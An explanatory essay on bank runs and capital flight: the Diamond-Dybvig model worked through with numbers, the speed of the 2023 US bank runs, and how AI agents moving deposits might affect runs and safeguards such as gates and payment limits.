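# Automated runs on banks and countries, and whether circuit breakers survive competition for returns

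## What are runs and circuit breakers, and what is the worry about automation?

In a run, many holders of a claim withdraw at once because each fears that the others will leave first. The claim is usually a bank deposit, though people also run on investment funds and on firms that rely on short-term borrowing. Countries face a related event, capital flight, in which residents and foreigners quickly move money abroad because they fear devaluation, default or capital controls. Banks, exchanges and governments have built defences against these events, including the circuit breaker, a preset rule that halts or limits trading when prices move by a stated amount.

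Many of these defences assume that a person decides to move the money and that managers and officials have hours or days to respond. Software that moves money without waiting for a person puts both assumptions in doubt. A few hours could matter so much because of how a healthy bank fails.

### Why a solvent bank can fail

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and lends most of the money for years. It can be solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts, and still lack the cash to pay all its depositors at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave the standard account of why people set up such a fragile arrangement and why it sometimes collapses.

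Their model has three dates. At date 0 each person has one unit to invest, which grows to R > 1 by date 2 but returns only the original unit if cashed in at date 1. At date 1 each person learns privately whether she needs her money now or can wait. Nobody will sell her insurance against needing it early, because nobody else can check whether she does. A bank can supply something close to that insurance by promising r₁, a little more than 1, to anyone who withdraws at date 1 and dividing whatever is left at date 2 among those who waited. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, each of the others receives R(1 − r₁f)/(1 − f), or nothing if the withdrawals have used up the bank's assets.

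*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example of this. With 100 depositors who each put in 1, assets that return R = 2 if held to date 2, and 25 people who need cash early, the bank can pay 1.28 at date 1 and 1.813 at date 2. Risk-averse savers prefer that to investing alone, which would give them 1 at date 1 or 2 at date 2. But the bank has promised 1.28 on demand to 100 people while holding assets that would fetch only 100 at date 1, so it has nothing left if 79 of them withdraw. A depositor who doesn't need cash early will wait if she expects only the 25 to withdraw, but will withdraw if she expects more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to do so. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own choice while the others keep to theirs.

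A bank is exposed in this way if its loans lose value in a hurried sale, even if it promises people no more than they put in. Suppose 100 depositors each hold 1 in a bank that keeps 20 in cash and lends 80. The loans repay 1.1 per unit if held to the end, but fetch only 0.5 per unit if sold early. Suppose also, as Diamond and Dybvig do, that the depositors own the bank and share what remains. If nobody leaves, the bank ends with 20 + 88 = 108 against deposits of 100, and everyone gets 1.08.

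The first 20 withdrawals use up the cash. After that, the bank must sell two units of loans to pay out one. After n withdrawals, for n between 20 and 60, it holds 80 − 2(n − 20) = 120 − 2n in loans. These will repay 1.1 × (120 − 2n), shared among the remaining 100 − n depositors. After 26 withdrawals, each person who waits gets 74.8/74, just above 1. After 27, each gets 72.6/73, which is less than the 1 paid to everyone who withdrew. After 60, the bank has paid out its 20 in cash and the 40 it raised by selling loans that would have repaid 88, and the remaining 40 depositors get nothing.

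| Depositors who have left | Each who waits gets, if loans fetch 0.5 early | Each who waits gets, if loans fetch 0.8 early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.080 | 1.080 |
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 26 | 1.011 | 1.078 |
| 27 | 0.995 | 1.074 |
| 45 | 0.600 | 0.975 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.825 |

The right-hand column shows the same bank when it can sell its loans at a better price. Waiting pays more than leaving as long as fewer than 42 people have withdrawn, and the money lasts for 84 withdrawals. If the loans sold for their full face value, waiting would never pay less than leaving, and nobody would have a reason to run.

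The speed of a run matters because a bank with a week to find buyers, or another lender, will usually get a better price than a bank with an afternoon. In *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024), published after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard argue that a bank can find other funding or sell assets if withdrawals come slowly, but that fast withdrawals can bring it down before it does either. In the example, a faster run lowers the sale price, so fewer departures are enough to make leaving the sensible choice.

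### Strategic complementarity, and what sets a run off

Economists call this force strategic complementarity, which means that each person gains more from an action when more of the others take it. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, define it formally, using a definition from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff to a person who chooses eᵢ while everyone else chooses e. The game has strategic complementarity if the cross-derivative V₁₂ is positive, which means that a person gains more from raising eᵢ slightly when e is higher. Cooper and John prove that their game can have several symmetric equilibria only if it has this property. The property is not enough on its own, because a person's best response must also rise at least one for one with e at some level of e. They also show that complementarity produces a multiplier,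 in which a shock that would move one person slightly moves the whole group by more because each person reacts to the others' reactions.

Bank runs only partly fit the definition. In the example, the first 20 departures make waiting slightly more attractive, because those who leave give up their share of the interest. Between 20 and 60, each departure makes leaving more attractive. Beyond 60, the incentive to leave weakens again. A depositor who joins a queue of 60 others will almost certainly get her 1, whereas she would get nothing if she waited. If all 99 others are in the queue, she has only a 60 per cent chance of being paid. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, call this pattern one-sided complementarity, in which the incentive to withdraw is highest at the point where the bank just fails.

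Goldstein and Pauzner's larger complaint about the 1983 model is that it gives no way to work out how likely a run is. In Diamond and Dybvig's account, almost anything that depositors all notice could trigger one, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, or even sunspots. In Goldstein and Pauzner's version, the soundness of the bank's investments varies by chance, and each depositor sees a slightly imprecise signal of it without knowing exactly what the others have seen. This model has a single equilibrium, in which a run happens if and only if the bank's underlying condition falls below a critical level. Such a run can still be a panic, because over part of the range below that level, depositors would have stayed if they had believed that others would stay. The critical level depends partly on the bank's own terms, and a run becomes more likely as the bank promises more to those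 who leave early.

The disagreement matters because a pause in withdrawals may rescue a bank that faces a false rumour, but it will not fix bad loans. In both accounts, though, depositors act on what they think other depositors will do, so how news spreads is very important. Diamond notes that a bank benefits from a large lobby or fast tellers, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

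### Defences that calm depositors and defences that slow money

Deposit insurance guarantees depositors their money up to a limit, regardless of what other depositors do. Any amount above the limit is an uninsured deposit. A lender of last resort, normally the central bank, lends a bank cash against its assets so that the bank does not have to sell them in a hurry. A gate temporarily blocks or limits withdrawals from a fund or bank. A circuit breaker similarly pauses trading in a market after a large price move.

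Insurance and last-resort lending reduce the reason to run. The other two slow the movement of money, as do transfer limits and rules requiring a person to approve a payment. The argument about automation is mostly about these slowing measures, which are called "safeguards" here.

If a gate stops the bank in the example from paying after 20 withdrawals, the bank sells no loans, and the 80 people who remain share 88, or 1.1 each. Anyone who can wait does better by waiting, whatever she expects the others to do. Diamond and Dybvig prove more generally that when the bank knows how many people will truly need cash, the threat of suspending payments prevents a run, so the bank never has to carry it out. When that number varies, the result fails, and the gate may shut on people with real needs. Diamond and Dybvig also show that if the bank pays people in order of arrival, without knowing how many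 stand behind them, no contract can share risk as well as the ideal arrangement would. Deposit insurance backed by taxation can match that ideal, at least if the government can levy the right tax.

These protections all have drawbacks. A bank in the 1983 model can make itself immune to runs by paying people who withdraw early no more than their investment would fetch, but then it offers savers no advantage over investing on their own. Krogstrup and colleagues find a drawback in every practical remedy they consider. For instance, if banks must hold more safe, liquid assets, they may lend less to households and firms.

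### Three kinds of automation

The word "automated" covers very different systems, the simplest of which follow fixed rules. A standing sweep moves any balance above a chosen level into another account, and a stop-loss order sells a holding once its price falls to a level the owner chose beforehand. Such rules are already common in business. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes small and medium-sized firms whose cash-management platforms automate forecasting, sweeps and currency hedging. Fixed rules can cause a rush if many owners choose the same trigger, but anyone who can read the rules can predict what they will do.

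Trading algorithms use incoming market data to determine when to trade, how much and at what price, within a strategy that people have designed. They can do this in fractions of a second. They operate mainly in markets for assets such as shares, bonds and currencies, so exchanges have more experience than banks in halting them.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a chain of actions, such as transfers or trades, without a person approving each one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, distinguishes agents, which take consequential actions, from systems that only make predictions. Such agents already spend money. *AgentBank* (2026) describes agents that buy data, computing services and the work of other agents with limited human involvement, and proposes a bank for them that would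 hold only part of its deposits in reserve. It acknowledges that such a bank is vulnerable to runs, and more so when its depositors are automated. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the American brokerage Robinhood offers consumers agent accounts that keep the funds separate, cap what the agent may do and include a kill switch to shut the automation down.

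These categories overlap in practice. Krogstrup and colleagues imagine a tool that instantly shifts a customer's deposits between banks according to criteria such as the interest rate or how safe each bank seems. Moving money to the highest rate needs only a fixed rule, but judging safety from news reports and social media needs something nearer to an agent, and neither the customer nor the bank can know beforehand what it will conclude. Nagaraj and Lee also worry about agents that share one underlying model, because an error in that model affects all of them together. In their mathematics, adding more agents does not reduce this common risk. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so the result identifies a mechanism without measuring its size.

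### The argument in two steps

One worry about automation is that runs may happen too fast for people to respond. If software watches for the same signs of trouble and can move money at any hour, withdrawals that used to take days might take minutes, and managers, supervisors and central bankers would be too late to find cash or reassure depositors. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson lists AI management of liquidity among four systemic vulnerabilities and expects it to make the next crisis "faster and more vicious". Krogstrup and colleagues can imagine runs becoming much more frequent, but they call the effect of AI uncertain and point out that banks can use the same technology to watch withdrawal patterns and manage their cash. Researchers have also begun to test this behaviour by placing groups of AI agents in simulated bank runs, as in *Financial Fragility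 in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026).

The other claim is that competition may remove the safeguards that would slow such a run. Safeguards reduce returns in good years and help only in bad ones. Suppose the bank in the example kept 40 in cash instead of 20. Staying would then be the better choice until 45 depositors had withdrawn, up from 27, but in a quiet year each depositor would get 1.06 instead of 1.08. A customer who compares the two figures, or whose software does, may well move to a rival that pays 1.08. An institution could lose business in the same way by adding delays and approval steps.

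The argument depends on both claims, and each needs its own evidence. Very fast withdrawals are less dangerous if gates and transfer limits still work, and weak safeguards matter less if a run is slow enough to give officials a weekend to arrange a rescue.

Whether safeguards last depends on the penalties for keeping and for dropping them. An institution may lose returns or customers if it keeps safeguards that its rivals have dropped. If it drops them too, it may face fines, lawsuits or stricter supervision, and its owners may lose their money if it fails. Diamond and Dybvig saw that rescue policy affects the penalties for dropping safeguards. They observed that deposit insurance can protect depositors while the owners, directors and officers of a failed bank are still punished. But a central bank that always had to rescue banks short of cash would encourage them to take risks, even if it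 stepped in only when many failed together, and banks that had all dropped the same safeguard could expect to fail together.

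## How fast have bank runs become, and why?

Bank runs had become much faster before anyone let an AI agent move money. The best-known case is Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology firms. It held $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures*. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and hoped to raise capital. Its depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and another $100 billion of withdrawals was pending when California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The bank went from functioning to seized in roughly 36 hours, according to Lang and Saphir's *Speed of US bank failures to play starring role in Fed, FDIC post-mortems* (2023).

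Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank the first Twitter-fuelled bank run, and many people still blame phones and social media. Both probably helped, but the records of who withdrew, and how, point more to a small number of very large depositors, most of whose money was uninsured.

### Bank runs since 1984

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the most severe American runs of 1984, 2008 and 2022–23. Jonathan Rose used company reports, court filings and supervisors' reviews to work out what share of its deposits each bank lost, and over how many days.

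The percentages and durations for the American banks in the table come from Rose. The dollar amounts for Continental Illinois, Washington Mutual and First Republic are estimates, found by multiplying his percentages by each bank's total funding or deposits. The figures for Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in a rescue in March 2023, come from Credit Suisse's quarterly accounts.

| Bank | Run began | Amount withdrawn | Share of deposits | Time taken | Share insured |
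|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 7 May 1984 | about $10bn | 30% (of all funding) | 7 business days | 15% |
| Washington Mutual | 8 September 2008 | about $19bn | 10% | 12 business days | 74% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | $42bn, and $100bn queued | 25%, and 62% queued | 1 day | 6% |
| Signature Bank | 10 March 2023 | $18.6bn | 20%, and 9% queued | 1 day | 10% |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | about $100bn | 57% | 5 to 10 business days | 32% |
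| Credit Suisse | First quarter of 2023 | 67bn francs | 29% | Within the quarter | – |

Silicon Valley Bank lost nearly as large a share of its deposits in one day as Continental Illinois lost in seven business days. If the queued withdrawal requests had gone through, 87 per cent of its deposits would have left in two days. Much smaller outflows caused alarm in 2008. Observers called the run on Wachovia "massive" when it lost 4.4 per cent of its deposits over 15 business days. Supervisors at Citibank feared outflows of 2 per cent a day and noted that a loss of 7.2 per cent would use up its available cash.

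Recent bank runs moved at different speeds. First Republic lost about 14 per cent of its deposits on the first day, 23 per cent on the next business day and 20 per cent over the rest of the run. Credit Suisse's run came in two waves several months apart. It lost 138 billion francs of deposits in the first wave, in the last quarter of 2022.

### Electronic withdrawals are older than smartphones

Continental Illinois was about the eighth-largest bank in the United States when it ran into trouble. Irvine Sprague, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), described a calm lobby and a wire room where staff watched withdrawal orders arrive one after another. The bank had sold its corporate customers software that let them order transfers anywhere in the world from their own terminals. By 1977, a bank with a computer link to the Federal Reserve could wire money in a few minutes.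 Even in the Great Depression, most of the money that left banks went by wire, according to a history that Rose cites.

From this record, Rose concludes that technology introduced since the 1970s could make withdrawals by smaller uninsured depositors a few hours, or a day or two, faster. He finds little sign that depositors in 1984 or 2008 waited several days because they had no quicker way to withdraw. Even a cheque, which a large company would probably not have used, cleared in a little under two days in the 1970s.

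His estimate is a historian's judgement, not the result of a statistical test. It leaves technology a larger role than it first appears to, because a saving of a day or two, though small against Continental's ten calendar days, is longer than the whole run on Silicon Valley Bank. Phones also let a finance director act from a meeting or an airport, not just from a terminal at headquarters. Still, the companies that held most of the uninsured money in 1984 could already move it within minutes, and they took more than a week to remove 30 per cent of Continental's funding.

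### Who left in March 2023

Payment records give the clearest view of who ran. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential data from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks. For each bank i on each day t, they calculated

z = (n − μ) / σ,

where n is the bank's net payments received that day, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that figure over the year to February 2023. They left out payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks, because emergency loans arriving from them could have hidden a run. They counted a bank as having suffered a run if its z fell below −5 on any day from 9 to 14 March. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of daily readings in the preceding year were that low.

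Of the 663 banks that made enough payments to study, 22 met this test. Five had a run on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March, with some hit on both days. The value of payments leaving these banks more than tripled on the days of the runs, but the number of payments rose by only about 20 per cent. A crowd of small savers would have produced many more payments and a smaller rise in value.

Cipriani and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries payrolls, bills and most transfers between households' accounts. They found almost nothing unusual. The data cover only the part of the network that the Federal Reserve operates, about 60 per cent by value, and Fedwire records do not identify the customer behind a payment. Households might also have run later if the government had not stepped in. But if large numbers of ordinary customers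 had emptied their accounts by phone that week, the ACH data should have shown some sign of it.

Supervisors' reports on individual banks also show large, concentrated deposits. At Signature, the 60 largest depositors held 40 per cent of deposits, and the run consisted of just 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million. At Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms that lost about half its deposits in late 2022, the ten largest depositors held 48 per cent. The ten largest depositors at Silicon Valley Bank averaged $1.3 billion each.

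### How much of the speed does concentration explain?

Large accounts cannot be the whole explanation, because Continental Illinois had them too. Its ten largest creditors supplied 9 per cent of its funding, while the ten largest depositors at Silicon Valley Bank held 8 per cent of its deposits. Both banks had little insured money, although Silicon Valley Bank had even less. The two banks were fairly similar on these measures, yet money left Silicon Valley Bank about six times as fast per business day.

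Rose puts more weight on the connections between depositors. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries, while many of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were start-ups with the same venture capital backers. Those backers advised them to withdraw, and the start-ups talked to each other during the run. Many customers of Silvergate and Signature were cryptocurrency firms that used the banks' own networks to pay each other in real time, and at Silvergate they could see when a trading partner stopped doing business there. Depositors at all three banks could quickly learn what the others were doing. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve found that managers had assumed the bank's concentrated deposit base was more stable than it proved.

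This explanation fits First Republic less well. A larger share of its deposits was insured, and its customers do not seem to have shared venture capital backers in the same way. Yet it lost about 37 per cent of its deposits in two business days, far faster than Continental. One likely reason is that Silicon Valley Bank failed on the day First Republic's run began, which warned every depositor at similar banks at once. Phones, online banking and social media could also have contributed. There have been too few severe runs to tell how much of the extra speed came from each.

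The payments study also gives reason to doubt that runs have a single cause. The 22 banks that suffered runs had lower capital and cash on average, and higher uninsured deposits held by fewer depositors. Yet 148 of the 602 banks without a run were in the worst tenth on one of the four main measures of weakness, and 37 were in the worst tenth on two or more. Cipriani and colleagues found no unusual outflows in payments from the weakest of these banks. Runs hit 7.6 per cent of banks with publicly traded shares, compared with 1 per cent of private banks, and other differences between the two groups explained little of the gap. They suggest that share prices and public news help depositors to coordinate.

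### What Twitter added

Social media can spread such news quickly among people who have never met. For *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) collected about 5.4 million tweets that mentioned banks by their stock-market symbols between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. They asked whether banks discussed more on Twitter before the run suffered more during it. They had no daily deposit figures, so they mainly measured the severity of a run by the fall in a bank's share price.

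In the June 2023 version of the paper, the third of banks with the most Twitter exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their market value than the others. The August 2025 revision reduced the estimate to 4.3 points. In both versions, Twitter exposure mattered more at banks with the classic weaknesses and predicted larger deposit outflows over the first quarter of 2023. Heavy Twitter activity over four hours predicted further falls in share prices, which makes it less likely that people were only tweeting about losses that had already happened.

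In an earlier version of their paper, Cookson and colleagues linked more negative tweets to immediate falls in share prices. In the later version, they find that attention amplifies the risk of a run, especially when people retweet a message widely, but negative sentiment does not. This fits the idea that depositors respond to what they think others have seen.

Share prices, however, are a poor proxy for withdrawals. Cipriani and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 per cent that week suffered a run, and nine other banks suffered a run without such a fall. The Twitter results are therefore better evidence of investors' fears than of the hour when depositors moved their money.

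The order of the tweets about Silicon Valley Bank suggests a link between investors and depositors. Tweets using the stock symbol SIVB came first, probably from investors, and tweets using the bank's name surged later in the day. Users who described themselves as founders or entrepreneurs joined after the first surge and tended to use the name, as a customer would. From 8 to 13 March, people posted 6,528 tweets about withdrawing money from the bank or a run on it, roughly five times as many as for First Republic. Twitter probably sped up a conversation among depositors who already had other ways to reach each other, but no one knows how much longer the run would have taken without it.

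### Digital banking and slower outflows

Banking apps seem to have a clearer effect on a slower kind of withdrawal. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, studied what happens when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates and depositors can earn more elsewhere. Chicago Booth, where Zingales works, says the data cover 4,000 American banks between 2010 and 2022. In an early version of the paper, which the researchers described in ProMarket, a bank counted as "digital" only if its app had at least 300 reviews and a high number of reviews relative to the bank's deposits.

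A rise of 4.25 percentage points in the central bank's rate, about the size of the Federal Reserve's increase in 2022, reduced deposit growth by 7.2 per cent at non-digital banks and by 10.6 to 16.6 per cent at digital ones. To test whether digital banks simply attract customers who care more about interest rates, Koont and colleagues compared branches of the same bank in different counties. Outflows were larger in counties with more internet use, but only for digital banks. Counties with more digital banks also lost more deposits overall, even when the researchers predicted where those banks would be from their locations in 2009, before mobile banking spread. This suggests the technology made existing depositors more willing to move their money.

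These "walks" happen over months, so they are not evidence that apps turned a week-long run into a one-day run. But they can leave a bank more exposed before a run begins. When rates rise, a bank's long-term loans and bonds lose value, but its cheap deposits become more valuable because they cost less than other funding. This gain protects the bank only if depositors stay. Koont and colleagues calculate that once rates are high enough, a further rise reduces the value of a digital bank's deposits too.

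Banks can respond by paying higher interest on deposits. A study by Erel and co-authors found that seventeen banks operating mostly or entirely online raised their deposit rates much more than traditional banks did, and did not lose deposits. A bank that does this earns less profit instead of suddenly losing deposits.

### What still slowed withdrawals in 2023

Depositors waiting to withdraw $100 billion from Silicon Valley Bank could not do so until the next business day. At the time, Fedwire closed each weekday evening and did not reopen after Friday's close until Sunday night. The overnight closure gave managers a few hours to look for cash, although the bank could not arrange enough borrowing from the Federal Reserve in time. The weekend closure gave the authorities longer to respond, and at 6.15 p.m. on Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they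 would protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

Large depositors kept leaving other banks on Monday, and the payments were spread through the day as usual. If customers had queued their transfers before the guarantee was announced, the payments should have been concentrated in the morning. The guarantee covered only the two failed banks, but these withdrawals show that a weekend may give authorities little extra time to stop a run.

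The banks that survived mostly did so by borrowing. Cipriani and colleagues compared balance sheets on 8 and 15 March and found that deposits at the median bank that suffered a run had fallen by 4 per cent of assets, while its borrowing had risen by 4.5 per cent of assets. These banks did not noticeably sell securities, so they avoided the forced sales that cause the damage in bank-run models. Cipriani and colleagues report in a June 2026 revision that the surviving banks eventually replaced lost uninsured deposits with insured ones, at higher interest rates.

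Smaller depositors faced other delays. An ACH transfer could take up to two days to settle, and a customer needed an account elsewhere to receive the money. The need for a second account may explain why Friday's payments went mainly to the very largest banks, where many big companies already had accounts, while Monday's were spread more evenly. Banks also cap online transfers and hold payments that look like fraud, and many companies require a second employee to approve a large transfer. These checks probably slow households and small firms more than corporate treasurers, who arrange higher limits in advance, but none of the studies measures their effect during a run.

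Several of these limits have since loosened. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, opened in July 2023 and settles payments within seconds at any hour of any day. RTP, a similar service owned by large banks, raised its limit for a single payment from $1 million to $10 million in February 2025, and FedNow matched it that November. Each bank can still set a lower limit for its customers. The Federal Reserve also plans to open Fedwire on Sundays later this decade.

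The European Union has gone further: since October 2025, it has required euro-area banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to let customers send instant ones at any hour, with the money arriving within ten seconds. The industry has also dropped its cap of €100,000 per payment. Some restrictions remain, since customers can ask for their own limit and banks must check the payee's name against the account before sending the money.

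These changes matter most for smaller companies and at weekends. The average withdrawal from Signature would take two payments under the American limit, and the average balance of Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest depositors would take 130. For depositors that large, Fedwire is still the practical way to move money out. But a medium-sized firm with a few million dollars in a troubled bank may now be able to withdraw it on a Saturday, while officials are still arranging a rescue.

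Payment records suggest that depositors in the 2023 runs spent much of the time deciding whether to withdraw, and faster payments do not shorten that decision. On Friday 10 March, Fedwire was open all morning, and Silicon Valley Bank's troubles had been public for almost two days. The FDIC announced the bank's failure just before noon. The banks that suffered runs that day sent about 90 per cent of their payments by value after noon, compared with about 60 per cent on a normal day. Depositors could have moved their money hours earlier, and AI agents that read the news and act on it might not wait for an official announcement.

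## What would AI agents change about a bank run?

People use the phrase "agentic bank run" for two events. In the first, software steadily moves idle money from accounts that pay almost nothing to accounts that pay more. In the second, many agents decide at about the same time that a bank may fail, and they empty their owners' accounts. Only the second is a run, because the first doesn't require anyone to doubt the bank. But a long, steady loss of deposits can leave a bank so weak that its remaining customers have good reason to panic.

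### The drift towards higher interest

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global Management, described the drift on 27 September 2026. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* gives his essay's title as "Is an agentic bank run coming?" Slok compared average American accounts, which paid 0.1 per cent interest on checking and 0.4 per cent on savings, with eleven accounts at online banks and financial technology firms. The eleven paid 3.3 to 5 per cent, according to World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*. At these rates, $10,000 earns $10 a year in the average checking account and $330 to $500 in one of the eleven.

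Most people leave their money where it is because moving it is a chore. An agent could move it every day and bring it back in time to pay the bills. If every household used an agent, Slok argued, banks could lose much of the cheap funding they lend out, which would be a problem for the whole financial system. The newsletter essay *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* uses the term "inertia premium" for the extra profit that banks earn from customers who never compare rates.

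American households held $5.4 trillion in checking accounts and cash in mid-2026, according to Federal Reserve data in World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮*. If a tenth of that left accounts paying 0.1 per cent, and banks had to pay 4 per cent to replace it, their interest costs would rise by about $21 billion a year. Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty* reports that Ebrahim Poonawala, who follows banks for Bank of America, told clients such "deposit sorting" was a real threat to the industry's interest margin, the gap between what banks earn on loans and what they pay for funding. It also reports that an index of American bank shares had fallen 10.2 per cent from its August high. A journalist at Axios blamed part of that fall on Muse, a new personal agent from Meta. Share prices reflect what investors expect banks to earn, so the fall is not evidence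 that deposits have moved.

Savers have gradually moved large sums without AI. McKinsey reports that users of Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund, had moved $268 billion of idle cash into it by 2017. Raisin, a European marketplace for savings accounts, has placed more than $80 billion with over 250 banks. AI agents would remove the remaining effort, such as rechecking rates each month and opening another account.

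Slok's argument depends on how many people let an agent move their money, and so far there is little sign that they do. The data company Plaid connects Muse to more than 12,000 American financial institutions and apps. According to Plaid's announcement, users can see their balances, transactions, investments and mortgages, but there is no mention of moving money between accounts. Slok said only that such transfers might come soon. In a J.D. Power survey of 4,000 American adults in July 2026, about 40 per cent said they had asked an AI system for financial advice, which is a much smaller step than giving it control of an account.

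A gradual move to higher-paying accounts would also not empty the banking system, because several of the accounts that Slok recommends as comparisons belong to banks, which make loans too. SoFi Bank, for instance, was the 47th-largest American bank by deposits at the end of June 2026, with $46.8 billion. The system would lose cheap funding, and the banks that now depend on it would lose the most. They could keep their customers by paying higher rates, as the online banks in Erel's study did, but this would reduce their profits.

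### How a drift can end in a panic

A drift uses up the cash that a bank would need in a run. The example bank in the first section had 100 depositors, 20 in cash and 80 in loans that fetched only 0.5 per unit in a hurried sale. Leaving became the better choice once 27 people had withdrawn. Suppose agents first move 15 deposits to a rival that pays more, and the bank pays them out of its cash. It now has 85 depositors, 5 in cash and the same 80 in loans. After n further withdrawals, for n between 5 and 45, each person who waits gets

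1.1 × (90 − 2n) / (85 − n).

This falls below 1 at the twelfth withdrawal. The bank has lost 15 depositors who had no doubts about it, and just 12 people can now start a panic, down from 27. In practice, a slow drift gives the bank time to borrow or to sell loans at a fair price, so the danger is greatest when the drift is fast or the bank is slow to respond.

A drift can also make a bank insolvent if falling bond prices have already damaged it. Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits that cost it 0.1 per cent a year when the market rate is 4 per cent. The deposits save it 3.9 a year, or 19.5 if customers stay for five years, ignoring discounting and the cost of running the accounts. The bank also reports capital of 5, but its accounts leave out a loss of 10 in the market value of its bonds. Its true worth is 5 − 10 + 19.5 = 14.5. If agents cut the expected stay to one year, the saving shrinks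 to 3.9 and the bank's worth falls to −1.1, even if its bonds lose no more value, so uninsured depositors would be right to leave.

American accounting rules let banks record bonds this way if they intend to hold them until they are repaid. Koont, Santos and Zingales argue that bank regulation as a whole rests on the same assumption, that depositors rarely move. Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, which summarises their argument, reports that American bank deposits fell by $860 billion after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022, and that two-thirds of this money left before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The three economists call this outflow a quiet process that no deposit insurance can stop.

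The drift would also prepare customers to leave quickly. A household whose agent chases interest rates already has an account at another bank, has linked it to the first, and has given the agent permission to use both. The agent could use the same connections to move the household's money out in a run.

But agents could also make deposits safer as they move them. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so an agent told to protect the money as well as earn interest could spread a large balance over several banks until all of it was insured. A rumour would be less likely to start a run on a bank with many such customers. How much a drift of deposits adds to the risk of a panic therefore depends partly on what people ask their agents to do.

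### "Seconds" and "minutes"

At a congressional hearing on 4 June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for financial institutions, told banking regulators that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours. In an interview with Banking Dive, he imagined everyone having a personal agent with "standing orders" to move their money at the first rumour of trouble. The economist Simon Johnson also spoke of "seconds, not minutes" once AI systems detect a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*, but he told lawmakers that the exact effects were uncertain.

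In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), given on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that if many customers used similar agents, withdrawals could happen within minutes, too fast for the bank to manage its cash or for regulators to keep up. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he was giving his personal view and called himself an optimist about AI in the long run if people manage the risks.

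All three men were describing scenarios, and none of them cited a run that agents had caused or a measurement to support their estimates of seconds or minutes. CNA reports that 87 per cent of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November 2026 stability report named AI as a notable risk, but they were worried about cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices. The best way to judge the estimates is to follow a withdrawal from the first bad news to the arrival of the money.

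| Step | What takes a person time | What an agent could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hearing the news | Almost all of the delay | Someone must still publish or leak the news |
| Decision | Judging it, and asking colleagues or investors | Most of the delay | Any rule that the agent must consult its owner |
| Authorisation | Logging in and getting a second signature | All of it, if the owner approved withdrawals in advance | The bank's identity checks, fraud holds and payment limits |
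| Transfer | Opening an account elsewhere and entering the payment | Typing, and account opening if the agent did it earlier | Payment networks' hours and limits |
| Settlement | Seconds to two days, depending on the network | Nothing | The network's timetable and the bank's supply of cash |

AI agents could save the most time in the first two steps, because much of the delay in March 2023 came from depositors deciding whether to withdraw. Software with a fixed rule about what to do next could have acted on the evening of 8 March.

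Authorisation is harder to speed up. Fintech Takes explains that an agent can use a language model to turn a request, such as a transfer from savings to checking, into code that instructs the bank through the interfaces banks open to outside software. The bank must then decide whether to carry out the instruction. Barr said that large banks already see agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank cannot tell whether the agent is genuine or the customer has agreed. He did not name the banks or say how many cases there were. Some banks block outside agents.

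Barr wants banks to obtain explicit consent for each action. Under that rule, an agent could notice the trouble and prepare the transfer within seconds, but a person would still have to approve it, and many people would not do so at three in the morning. With Foster's standing orders, the owner instead gives consent months earlier and forgets about it. Whether a run takes seconds or hours therefore depends largely on whether customers can approve withdrawals in advance.

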